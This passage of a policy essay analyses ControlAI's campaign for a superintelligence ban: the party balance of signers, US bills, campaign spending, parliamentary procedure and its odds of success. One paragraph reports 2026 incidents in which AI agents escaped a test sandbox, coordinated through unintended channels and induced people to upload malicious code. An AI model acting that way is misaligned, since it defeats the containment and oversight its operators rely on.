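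Politicians started further apart. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023, in which Republican officials were consistently less keen on regulating AI than Democrats. Support rose in 2023, and by then most of the Republicans wanted regulation too. That is encouraging, but supporting regulation commits an official to much less than backing a ban.

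### The parties on the British list

ControlAI lists its UK supporters without their parties. The table sorts the 44 MPs on the May 2026 list by the party each was elected for in 2024.

| Party | MPs elected | Signers | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 25 | 6% |
| Conservative | 121 | 3 | 2% |
| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 1 | 1% |
| Scottish National Party | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Reform UK | 5 | 0 | 0% |
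| Green | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| SDLP and Alliance (Northern Ireland) | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Others, including the Speaker | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| **All MPs** | **650** | **44** | **7%** |

The list leans left because the Greens, Plaid Cymru and the Scottish National Party have 30 percent of the signers but under 3 percent of the seats in the House of Commons. Labour is slightly underrepresented, with 57 percent of the signers and 63 percent of the seats. If the signers matched the Commons by party, about eight would be Conservatives and five Liberal Democrats.

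Ideology can't be the whole explanation, because the Liberal Democrats don't support leaving technology companies unregulated, yet only one of their 72 MPs signed. Conservatives are also much better represented in the Lords, where they account for about 17 of the 44 peers named on the page. Many of the 121 Conservative MPs have frontbench jobs, which may make them more careful about what they sign.

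ControlAI has chosen the six names at the top of its page well. They are two Conservatives, two Labour politicians, an independent peer and a Plaid Cymru MP. A Conservative who reads only those names will think the campaign is evenly balanced, but one who reads the whole page may not.

ControlAI's current list of signers includes no Reform UK MPs. This could become the list's most serious gap if the party, which led national polls for much of 2025, enters government.

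### When one party carries the cause

The Conservative Environment Network, which shrank from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election, shows the risk of relying on a single party. Its members don't seem to have lost their seats because of their views. The Conservatives as a whole fell from 365 seats in 2019 to 121, so the network had about 36 percent of the party's MPs at its peak and 40 percent after the election. Corporate Knights' *More than 60% of anti-green Conservative MPs lost seats in U.K. election* shows that the network's opponents did about as badly. The network shrank along with its party, and its remaining MPs went into opposition.

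The network then had to win over a new leader. PoliticsHome's *Tory leadership candidates warned net zero scepticism is electoral mistake* describes how the network lobbied the six candidates, one of whom, James Cleverly, praised its "sensible, Conservative solutions". Kemi Badenoch won. By July 2026 she was vowing to purge former MPs and prospective candidates who support net zero, according to *Kemi Badenoch criticised for vowing to purge former Tory MPs* (Barber, 2026), an article on a left-leaning website.

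Republicans in the US House have a similar group, the Conservative Climate Caucus. Before the 2026 midterms, 11 of its 66 members were in tight races and 15 more were leaving the House or had lost primaries. Davidson and Cama (2026), in *Conservative climate movement faces a blue wave wipeout*, quote Alex Flint, who runs a conservative climate group, as saying that members would lose "not because of that issue, but because it's a wave election". Republicans in swing districts use climate policy to look moderate, and they are the first to lose their seats in a bad year for the party. Republicans who work with Democrats on AI could be just as vulnerable.

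ControlAI's British list has the same weakness. If Labour lost two-thirds of its seats, as the Conservatives did in 2024, and signers did no better than other Labour MPs, about 17 of Labour's 25 signers would lose their seats. The new government would probably come from parties that had supplied few signers or none.

Organisers can spread the political risk across parties, though this is difficult. The climate campaign Zero Hour runs the secretariat of the Climate and Nature Crisis Caucus, a cross-party group of MPs and peers. Six of its ten officers are Labour, two are Liberal Democrats, one is a Green and one is a Conservative. Three of the officers (Carla Denyer, Alex Sobel and Nadia Whittome) have also signed ControlAI's statement. They may just be MPs who worry about large dangers, but a Conservative who keeps seeing the same names could conclude that AI safety is another environmental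 campaign.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

A partisan backlash is even harder to prevent in the United States, because its two parties oppose each other on most issues and the leading proposal for a ban comes from the left. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, sponsors the bill with Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence (broadly defined), pause advanced AI, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Companies would have to give the department their plans before developing a system and get its approval before releasing one to the public. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Cappelletti reported penalties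 of up to 20 years in prison and thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

Conservatives could easily dislike the bill for reasons unrelated to extinction. It would create a large federal department and seek a treaty, and in June Sanders had proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a sovereign wealth fund, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). A Republican could see the ban as part of the same programme.

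Reason and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation attacked the bill for restricting useful AI. Roll Call reported that even Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and wants a verifiable deal with China, would not endorse it. He said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but thought "a more measured approach is necessary". Some people in the industry objected to a domestic pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

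These objections are mostly to what the bill says, and they would still apply if a Republican had introduced it. There were also signs of cooperation. A week before introducing the bill, Sanders spoke at an AI conference that Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, attended. The bill's backers also included AI company employees, who are not an obvious constituency of the left.

Nobody knows whether the bill turned Republicans against a ban. The September poll that reported results by party was taken after Sanders and Casar announced their plan but a week before they introduced the bill, and no one appears to have repeated its questions since.

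### Trump's changing remarks

For Republican voters Trump's cue probably matters more than Sanders's, and in autumn 2026 it kept changing:

- On 14 September he called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.
- On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call.
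- On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting it commissioned a report on AI risk that will cover control of the models, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.
- In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the US far behind China, Reuters reported.
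- On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

Trump refers to the race with China throughout these remarks, but he has gone back and forth on whether the danger is real. This leaves Republican lawmakers some room, since those who want safety rules can quote his remark about guardrails and those who oppose them can quote his remark about a hoax.

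Republican Celeste Maloy sponsors the SAFE AI Act with two Democrats, and fellow Republican Nathaniel Moran co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act. But even at his most cautious, Trump asks for less than a ban, so a Republican who backs one would have to go well beyond him. Republicans might more easily accept an international ban if Trump presented it as a deal with President Xi, made from a position of strength, than if Sanders proposed it.

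### Campaign money and the midterms

A lawmaker who speaks out on AI may also face millions of dollars in hostile advertising. Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, set out to discourage AI regulation. Hashim and Irwin found that by October 2026 the group and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million. They spent $8.2 million of that, or 29 percent, opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York legislator known for a state AI safety law.

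Bores lost, though the money may not have decided the race. The winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. But a lawmaker with no strong feelings about AI might remember only that an $8 million campaign targeted someone who took up the issue. In Kuran's model of why people hide their views, fear of such a campaign is another reason to stay silent.

The threat had shrunk by October. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the previous quarter, Brockman had withdrawn $25 million after OpenAI's staff objected, and Conway regretted donating. Rival groups that support AI safety were raising money quickly. Leading the Future had also spent $200,000 to support Moran, despite his Kill Switch Act.

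The next round of political spending may be worse for a campaign that wants support from both parties. Hashim and Irwin think that Leading the Future courted donors of both parties and then put them off with partisan moves, and they expect it to return with a "much more partisan" plan for 2028. On the other side, Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that attacks Republicans over AI, announced $4 million in spending, and Anthropic-backed Public First gave $3 million to a group supporting the Democrat Scott Wiener. If the industry's money goes to Republicans and the safety groups' money to Democrats, the parties could divide over AI even if every voter agreed about extinction risk.

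The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's analysis of the results concluded that AI had decided few races, that pro-safety groups had done well and that strong legislation had become much more likely. But such legislation would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto, and the Democrats can't reach two-thirds without Republican votes.

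Victory also gives Democrats a reason to prefer a fight, because a bill that Trump vetoes would make a good campaign issue for 2028, perhaps a better one than a compromise he signs. Abdul El-Sayed, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, had already campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, calling AI "the existential crisis of our time". Candidates who talk like this tell more people about extinction risk, as ControlAI wants, but they also give Republican voters a reason to see it as a Democratic issue.

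### Whom to ask first, and who should announce

Campaigners should ask the less willing party first, or at least at the same time, so that the list of signers doesn't suggest the issue belongs to one party. In Britain, six more Conservative MPs would bring the party's share of the signers up to its share of the Commons. ControlAI could look for them through the 17 or so Conservative peers who support its campaign, since they know the party's MPs and don't face re-election.

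In the US, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 offices in five months, with roughly one person doing the work. The group thinks a $50 million budget would let it meet every member within three to six months. Until then, it has to choose whom to meet, and a meeting with a conservative committee chair is worth more than one with another progressive who already agrees.

Who makes the announcement also matters. In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland showed 1,850 people an appeal about climate change that stressed either the environment or national security. They attributed it to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists. The appeal could have more effect when it was attributed to military or Republican leaders.

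Suppose 75 of every 100 voters in each party support a ban. If Democrats announce it alone, gaining five more of their own voters but losing 15 Republicans, support falls from 150 to 140 out of 200. Worse for a Republican lawmaker, only 60 of every 100 Republican voters now back the ban, and those 60 are probably the party's less committed voters. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who thinks US institutions have been too slow to act on AI, would be a safer choice to announce it, ideally beside one politician from each party.

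### Whether a bill should wait for both parties

Waiting may take too long for people who think superintelligence could arrive before 2030. It also gives the reluctant party a veto, and its members might demand a bill too weak to stop anything. Sanders and Casar at least gave the public and other lawmakers a real text to debate.

The House Climate Solutions Caucus, founded in 2016, admitted members only in pairs, one from each party. This kept the group balanced, but many of its Republicans left Congress after the 2018 midterms. The rule also didn't screen out members who cared more about being seen in the caucus than about climate policy, such as Matt Gaetz, who had introduced a bill to abolish the Environmental Protection Agency.

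For a ban, the best compromise is probably for sponsors to publish a draft for comment early but hold back the formal introduction, with its press conference and party logos, until someone from the other party has joined them. They should also set a deadline, perhaps six months, after which they introduce the bill anyway. Otherwise the other party could stop it by doing nothing.

### Signs that a backlash has begun

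Campaigners who want to notice a backlash early should watch for changes that party loyalty would cause and new facts about AI would not:

- **A widening gap on safety.** Pollsters should repeat the September question on safety and innovation. If Democrats stayed at 80 percent while Republicans fell from 73 to 55, party loyalty would be the likeliest explanation.
- **Undecided Republicans taking sides.** The 42 percent who were unsure about Trump's handling of AI matter more than those who approve. If most of them move to approval after one of his speeches, without any change in policy, they are following his cue.
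- **Signers going quiet.** Members of the Conservative Climate Caucus toned down their rhetoric after Trump took office in 2025, without leaving the group. A list of names would miss this, so campaigners need to count speeches by party.
- **Leaders punishing dissent.** A leader who threatens to deselect candidates over a position, as Badenoch did over net zero, has made it a test of loyalty. No British party leader appears to have done this over superintelligence.
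- **One party's lawmakers repeating the same phrase.** Trump has already supplied the word "hoax". If Republican lawmakers who used to ask worried questions about extinction start using it too, a briefing from ControlAI will no longer be enough to win them back.

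## Turning signatures into a ban

No country had banned superintelligence by December 2026, and turning signatures into a ban is the least tested part of ControlAI's plan. Most signatories are backbenchers and peers. They can raise a subject as often as they like, but ministers decide which bills get time in Parliament, and only ministers can negotiate a treaty.

### What a backbencher can do without ministers

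A British backbencher who wants a new law without the government's help usually relies on a private member's bill. MPs debate these bills in order on a few Fridays each session, stopping at half past two. A clerk then reads out the titles of the bills they didn't reach, and each can go forward without a debate if nobody shouts "Object". Somebody nearly always does, often a government whip, which postpones the bill to another date.

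This happened in 2025 to Zero Hour's Climate and Nature Bill. One bill after another met the same shout that Friday, according to Westminster Brief, a site that republishes parliamentary proceedings. Members put off the climate bill until 29 May 2026. Zero Hour has won the support of 192 MPs since 2020, more than four times as many as have signed ControlAI's statement.

Alex Sobel's bill for a ban had a further disadvantage because he introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule. The rule lets an MP make a short speech in favour of a new law, but gives the bill lower priority than those of MPs who won a place in an annual ballot.

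Backbenchers can also try to amend a bill that the government wants to pass, as Sobel did in March. This solves the problem of time, but the government normally has the votes to defeat the amendment.

Parliament has even less control over treaties. Ministers can open negotiations without asking it, and the Commons has a formal say only at the end, when it can delay ratification. ControlAI's bill would get round this by requiring the government to seek a global ban, as Pinsent Masons explains. But the bill can't pass without the government's help, so ministers would have to agree to this requirement.

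A committee hearing is probably the easiest official act for legislators to bring about, because a committee can call witnesses without ministers' permission. Miotti and colleagues credit their one staff member in Canada with prompting several hearings on AI risk. The witnesses included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI. Hearings put the argument on the record, but the government can ignore them.

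ControlAI counts on pressure from backbenchers, voters and journalists to persuade ministers eventually. It also plans to approach ministers and officials directly in the UK and the US.

### Who meets ministers

AI companies already do this. lgonza and a co-author searched UK disclosures from October 2024 to December 2025 and found at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI. The department then responsible for AI held 314 of these meetings, or about five a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all the organisations from outside the industry had 28 combined.

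lgonza gives the ratio of industry to other voices at that department as 8.7 to 1. This doesn't quite fit the counts, since 314 to 28 would be about 11 to 1, but the imbalance is large either way.

The effect of this imbalance is harder to judge. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, as lgonza acknowledges, and the disclosures omit informal contacts and meetings with special advisers. ControlAI has also briefed the Prime Minister's office.

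The companies do not always ask ministers to leave them alone, either. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a committee of MPs that he had spoken directly to leading people in the AI labs, including Anthropic, and that some of them thought intervention was needed. "Even they are becoming worried", he said, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), published by Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee.

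This should also worry supporters of a ban, because a company that asks for guardrails expects to keep building AI under them. If ministers take their idea of strict regulation from such companies, they may adopt rules the companies can accept and believe they have dealt with the problem.

### What Parliament asked for and what the government did

In December 2025, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in a written answer that there was considerable uncertainty about superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (UK Parliament). The two House of Lords debates followed in January. When peers returned to the subject on 3 February, the government described its work with the G7, the G20, the United Nations and others on international safety standards (Westminster Brief), but it did not offer to restrict research.

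Sobel's amendment of 18 March was the first attempt to put superintelligence into British law. It would have let ministers order a shutdown in an emergency, which lgonza summarises as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. Ministers would also have had to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. They could have used the power only once something had gone badly wrong, and a superintelligence that had escaped human control might prevent anyone from switching it off. The Commons had not considered the amendment by June.

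On 7 September Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs that the government would instead consider whether a code of practice or technical guidance on cyber-security should cover autonomous AI in more detail. It had also committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a team that could respond to incidents involving AI agents.

Sobel introduced his bill the next day, and the government rejected it at once. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A minister can write this without planning to do anything, and although the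 "full range" literally includes a ban, the government had refused one two weeks earlier.

The Commons listed the bill for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on 13 November. That debate almost certainly did not happen. Six days later Ben Lake opened a debate that Davies called the first on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber. Davies would have been wrong if MPs had just debated Sobel's bill. Most likely they never reached it, and somebody shouted "Object" or Sobel agreed to a later date. Lake's debate was on a backbench motion, which gave ministers something to answer but could not change the law.

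Burnham then went further than any of his ministers had. He set out four principles on 30 November:

1. People must be able to control AI at every level, tell when it is going wrong, and intervene.
2. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly.
3. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the labs, must be able to check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI should do good, which for Burnham includes keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

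None of these principles is a ban. A developer could satisfy all four and keep working towards superintelligence, although someone who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence could argue that the first rules it out. Burnham wants a G20 deal in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The MPs and peers who wrote to him in September had asked him to use that presidency to pursue a ban, but he has not adopted that policy.

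### Whether the campaign caused any of this

ControlAI drafted the bill, and probably no one else would have written that text. It's much less clear that the campaign caused the wider interest in superintelligence, because in 2026 politicians had several other reasons to be interested.

The most obvious is that summer's AI incidents. In those Narayan described to MPs, operators had left AI agents to work for hours or days with little supervision. One agent used an unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through an unintended channel. Some agents tried to get real people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute all reported incidents. Narayan added that they all happened in testing or development, and that existing good practice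 would almost certainly have prevented them.

OpenAI also stopped some of its own training. It announced a two-week pause in August, and it paused work on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them gained limited internet access. The later pause came too late to have prompted Sobel's bill or the letter to Burnham, but it may have influenced what Burnham said in November.

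Other groups were campaigning at the same time. In a letter published by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition told the Senate on 16 September that the most advanced AI poses "plausibly existential risks to humanity". Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies signed it, but ControlAI did not. The signatories cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and called for binding federal standards and independent audits but not a ban.

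Burnham said he had been moved by his talks with the labs and other leaders, and by advice from the AI Security Institute. The institute had written to him the day before he spoke (AI Security Institute, 2026). He read out its conclusion that AI's capabilities could, on the current course, "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the institute stressed that it was highly uncertain. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Byrne thought the principles echoed a report his committee had published two weeks earlier.

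Prime ministers seldom credit pressure groups, so Burnham's account doesn't show that ControlAI had no effect. Dozens of MPs had already raised the subject, which may have made it easier for him to speak. But if the institute and the labs would have alarmed him anyway, the campaign did not cause the speech.

The two Lords debates, the March amendment and the first 125 signatures all came before the summer's incidents, so the incidents can't explain them. Sobel was already trying to change the law in March and would quite possibly have introduced a bill without the incidents. In PoliticsHome he called recent events "an early warning shot", which suggests that they made the issue more urgent for him but didn't change his mind.

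The September letter came after the incidents, and they probably help to explain why it drew so many more names than the amendment.

One explanation that fits the evidence is that the incidents made politicians want to act, and the campaign made some of them want a ban. The American coalition responded to the same summer's incidents by asking for standards and audits. In Westminster, where ControlAI had spent nearly two years briefing lawmakers, dozens asked for a ban. The US bill complicates this explanation, because its sponsors proposed a ban in a country where ControlAI had only one or two people briefing Congress. Global News' headline, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, linked the bill to fears of AI agents.

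### Evidence that would separate the causes

ControlAI keeps a record of whom it has briefed, so it could count how many briefed and unbriefed lawmakers have spoken about extinction since June 2026. If the incidents were the main reason lawmakers spoke, the number should have risen sharply in both groups. But a higher number among the briefed would be weak evidence that the briefings worked, because lawmakers who accept a meeting are more interested to begin with.

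Inviting lawmakers at random would solve this. The new US Congress would be a good place to try it, since ControlAI had met only 18 members when it published its budget plan. It could pick 500 members it hasn't met and invite a random half to a briefing in the spring and the other half in the autumn. Before the autumn briefing, it should compare everyone invited in the spring, including those who declined, with everyone not yet invited, because dropping those who declined would bring back the original problem. If 45 of the 250 invited members and 25 of the other 250 spoke publicly about extinction within six months, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 100 trials.

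The result would probably understate the campaign's effect, because briefed members talk to colleagues who haven't been briefed, and ControlAI counts on this. ControlAI would also have to delay meetings it considers urgent, although one or two people can't meet everyone at once anyway.

Comparing countries would test the effect of a whole campaign, including its publicity. Every democracy heard about the same incidents, but ControlAI's staff brief lawmakers in only four. Australia would be a useful comparison because Davies reported that AI agents had breached government systems there, so its politicians had at least as much reason for alarm as British ones. If Australian MPs called for a ban about as often as British MPs did, ControlAI's two years in Westminster would look much less important. If they mostly called for better cyber-security, the campaign probably influenced what British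 MPs asked for.

This test covers only a handful of countries, so it can't be conclusive. ControlAI may have started where it expected a good reception, and Britain has both a government institute that tests AI and a large part of Google DeepMind. Researchers could improve the test by using the dates on which ControlAI enters new countries. ControlAI hopes to work in all the G7 countries, and if it entered them in a random order, researchers could compare the countries it had entered with those it hadn't yet reached.

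Wording can also help to trace influence. ControlAI defines superintelligence by its ability to defeat or evade the authorities, and this definition is unusual enough that a lawmaker who repeats it probably got it from the campaign. Burnham's principle about experts working inside the labs doesn't come from ControlAI's statement, and sounds more like what American senators and Byrne's committee have proposed.

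### The 10 percent estimate

Miotti and colleagues estimate a 10 percent chance of success on $50 million a year and a 30 percent chance on $500 million. These estimates depend on six conditions and, as they admit, mostly on gut feeling. They also describe the $50 million as very rough, and think the true figure could be between $30 million and $80 million. The table gives two sets of chances, neither of them theirs, that would each produce the 10 percent estimate.

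| Condition | If all six are equally likely | If the last is the hardest |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast | 68% | 83% |
| Its cautious estimates hold, such as how many views an advertisement buys | 68% | 83% |
| Its methods work at $50 million a year, and it can keep raising that much | 68% | 83% |
| The issue becomes one of the ten most salient in the US and two or three other major countries | 68% | 83% |
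| Governments act on an accurate understanding of the risk, and public debate doesn't get confused | 68% | 83% |
| The US, China and other major powers join and enforce a ban, or the countries that join can deter the rest | 68% | 25% |
| **All six** | **10%** | **10%** |

The six conditions are not independent. For example, a campaign that makes superintelligence a leading issue will find it easier to raise money. When success on one condition makes the others likelier, multiplying separate estimates gives an answer that is too low. One of the authors first tried to avoid this by estimating each chance on the assumption that the earlier conditions had been met. With that method, putting the final condition at 25 percent requires an average of 83 percent for the other five, which is optimistic for a list that includes getting four countries to rank superintelligence alongside the cost of living.

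The 30 percent estimate requires a probability of about 82 percent for each of the six conditions. Ten times the money could buy more advertising and better staff, but it would also make the first condition harder to meet, because an organisation that grows faster is more likely to lose its culture. It is also hard to see how ControlAI could spend the money to win over China. The plan gives priority to the G7 because those are the most powerful countries the authors are confident "can be influenced democratically", and China isn't one of them. They expect China's interests to match everyone else's once its government accepts that superintelligence might kill everybody. They may be right, but other governments would have to persuade Beijing.

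The estimate omits two things. The first is the chance of a ban without ControlAI. If the incidents and the other campaigns would produce a ban 7 percent of the time anyway, $50 million a year adds 3 percentage points, not 10. Frightening events make a ban more likely, but they may reduce the share of that likelihood that a donor to ControlAI can take credit for.

The six conditions also leave out the possibility that somebody builds superintelligence before the ban takes effect. If the 10 percent doesn't already allow for this, and there is a 40 percent chance of it happening, the estimate falls to 6 percent.

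### Whether there is enough time

By late 2026 the most alarmed observers thought superintelligence could come within a year or two. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models, that this seemed to be speeding up development, and that nobody knew how far the acceleration would go. If the short estimates are right, the campaign looks far too slow, because at the current rate of signing ControlAI won't have a majority of MPs until the 2030s.

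The best British precedent took too long as well. The Big Ask campaign quickly won a promise of legislation, but the Climate Change Act didn't become law until November 2008, three and a half years after the campaign launched, and it bound only one country. A ban on superintelligence also needs a treaty. Burnham's G20 deal would come in 2027 at the earliest, and the G20 works by consensus and can't enforce what it agrees.

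People who think there is enough time can reply that governments don't wait for a majority of signatures. On 7 September Narayan told MPs that ordinary security measures would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents. Twelve weeks later his prime minister was warning that AI might outrun human control. The growth of ControlAI's list gave no sign of such a quick change. On this view, the list, the briefings and the draft bill are meant to have people and a text ready when something frightens a government into acting.

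The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests shows how quickly a ban can happen. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union had been arguing about a test ban since 1958. After the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war in October 1962, negotiators in Moscow reached agreement the following July in less than two weeks, and the treaty was in force by October. They could move quickly because the arguments and drafts already existed.

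But the treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify, and the superpowers continued them for almost three decades. Frightened governments had banned only the tests they could agree to ban. Governments frightened by AI might do something similar, for example by requiring companies to report incidents and let inspectors in, while research towards superintelligence continued. ControlAI has tried to prevent that kind of half-measure by talking only about extinction.

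The incidents of 2026 tested the argument that governments act after a scare. They were alarming, ministers took them seriously, and a draft ban was available from the day after Narayan's statement, but the British government still chose principles and narrower measures. Supporters of the strategy can say that nobody died, that the campaign had far less than $50 million, and that a worse incident would have a bigger effect. This amounts to hoping for a survivable disaster that is serious enough to change policy.

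A supporter's view of when superintelligence will arrive should affect how they want ControlAI to spend its money. Someone who expects it in ten years or more can reasonably favor spending on advertising, local groups and the slow replacement of signers who lose their seats. Someone who expects it in two should care much more about ministers, national security officials and a treaty text that is ready to sign, and rather less about adding backbenchers to an already long list of signers.

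Even the faster parts of ControlAI's plan would take six to nine months. If a donor provided the $50 million in January 2027 and ControlAI took three months to hire about 18 people to brief Congress, their three to six months of meetings would finish between the end of June and the end of September. Congress would only then begin to consider a ban, and negotiations with China would follow.
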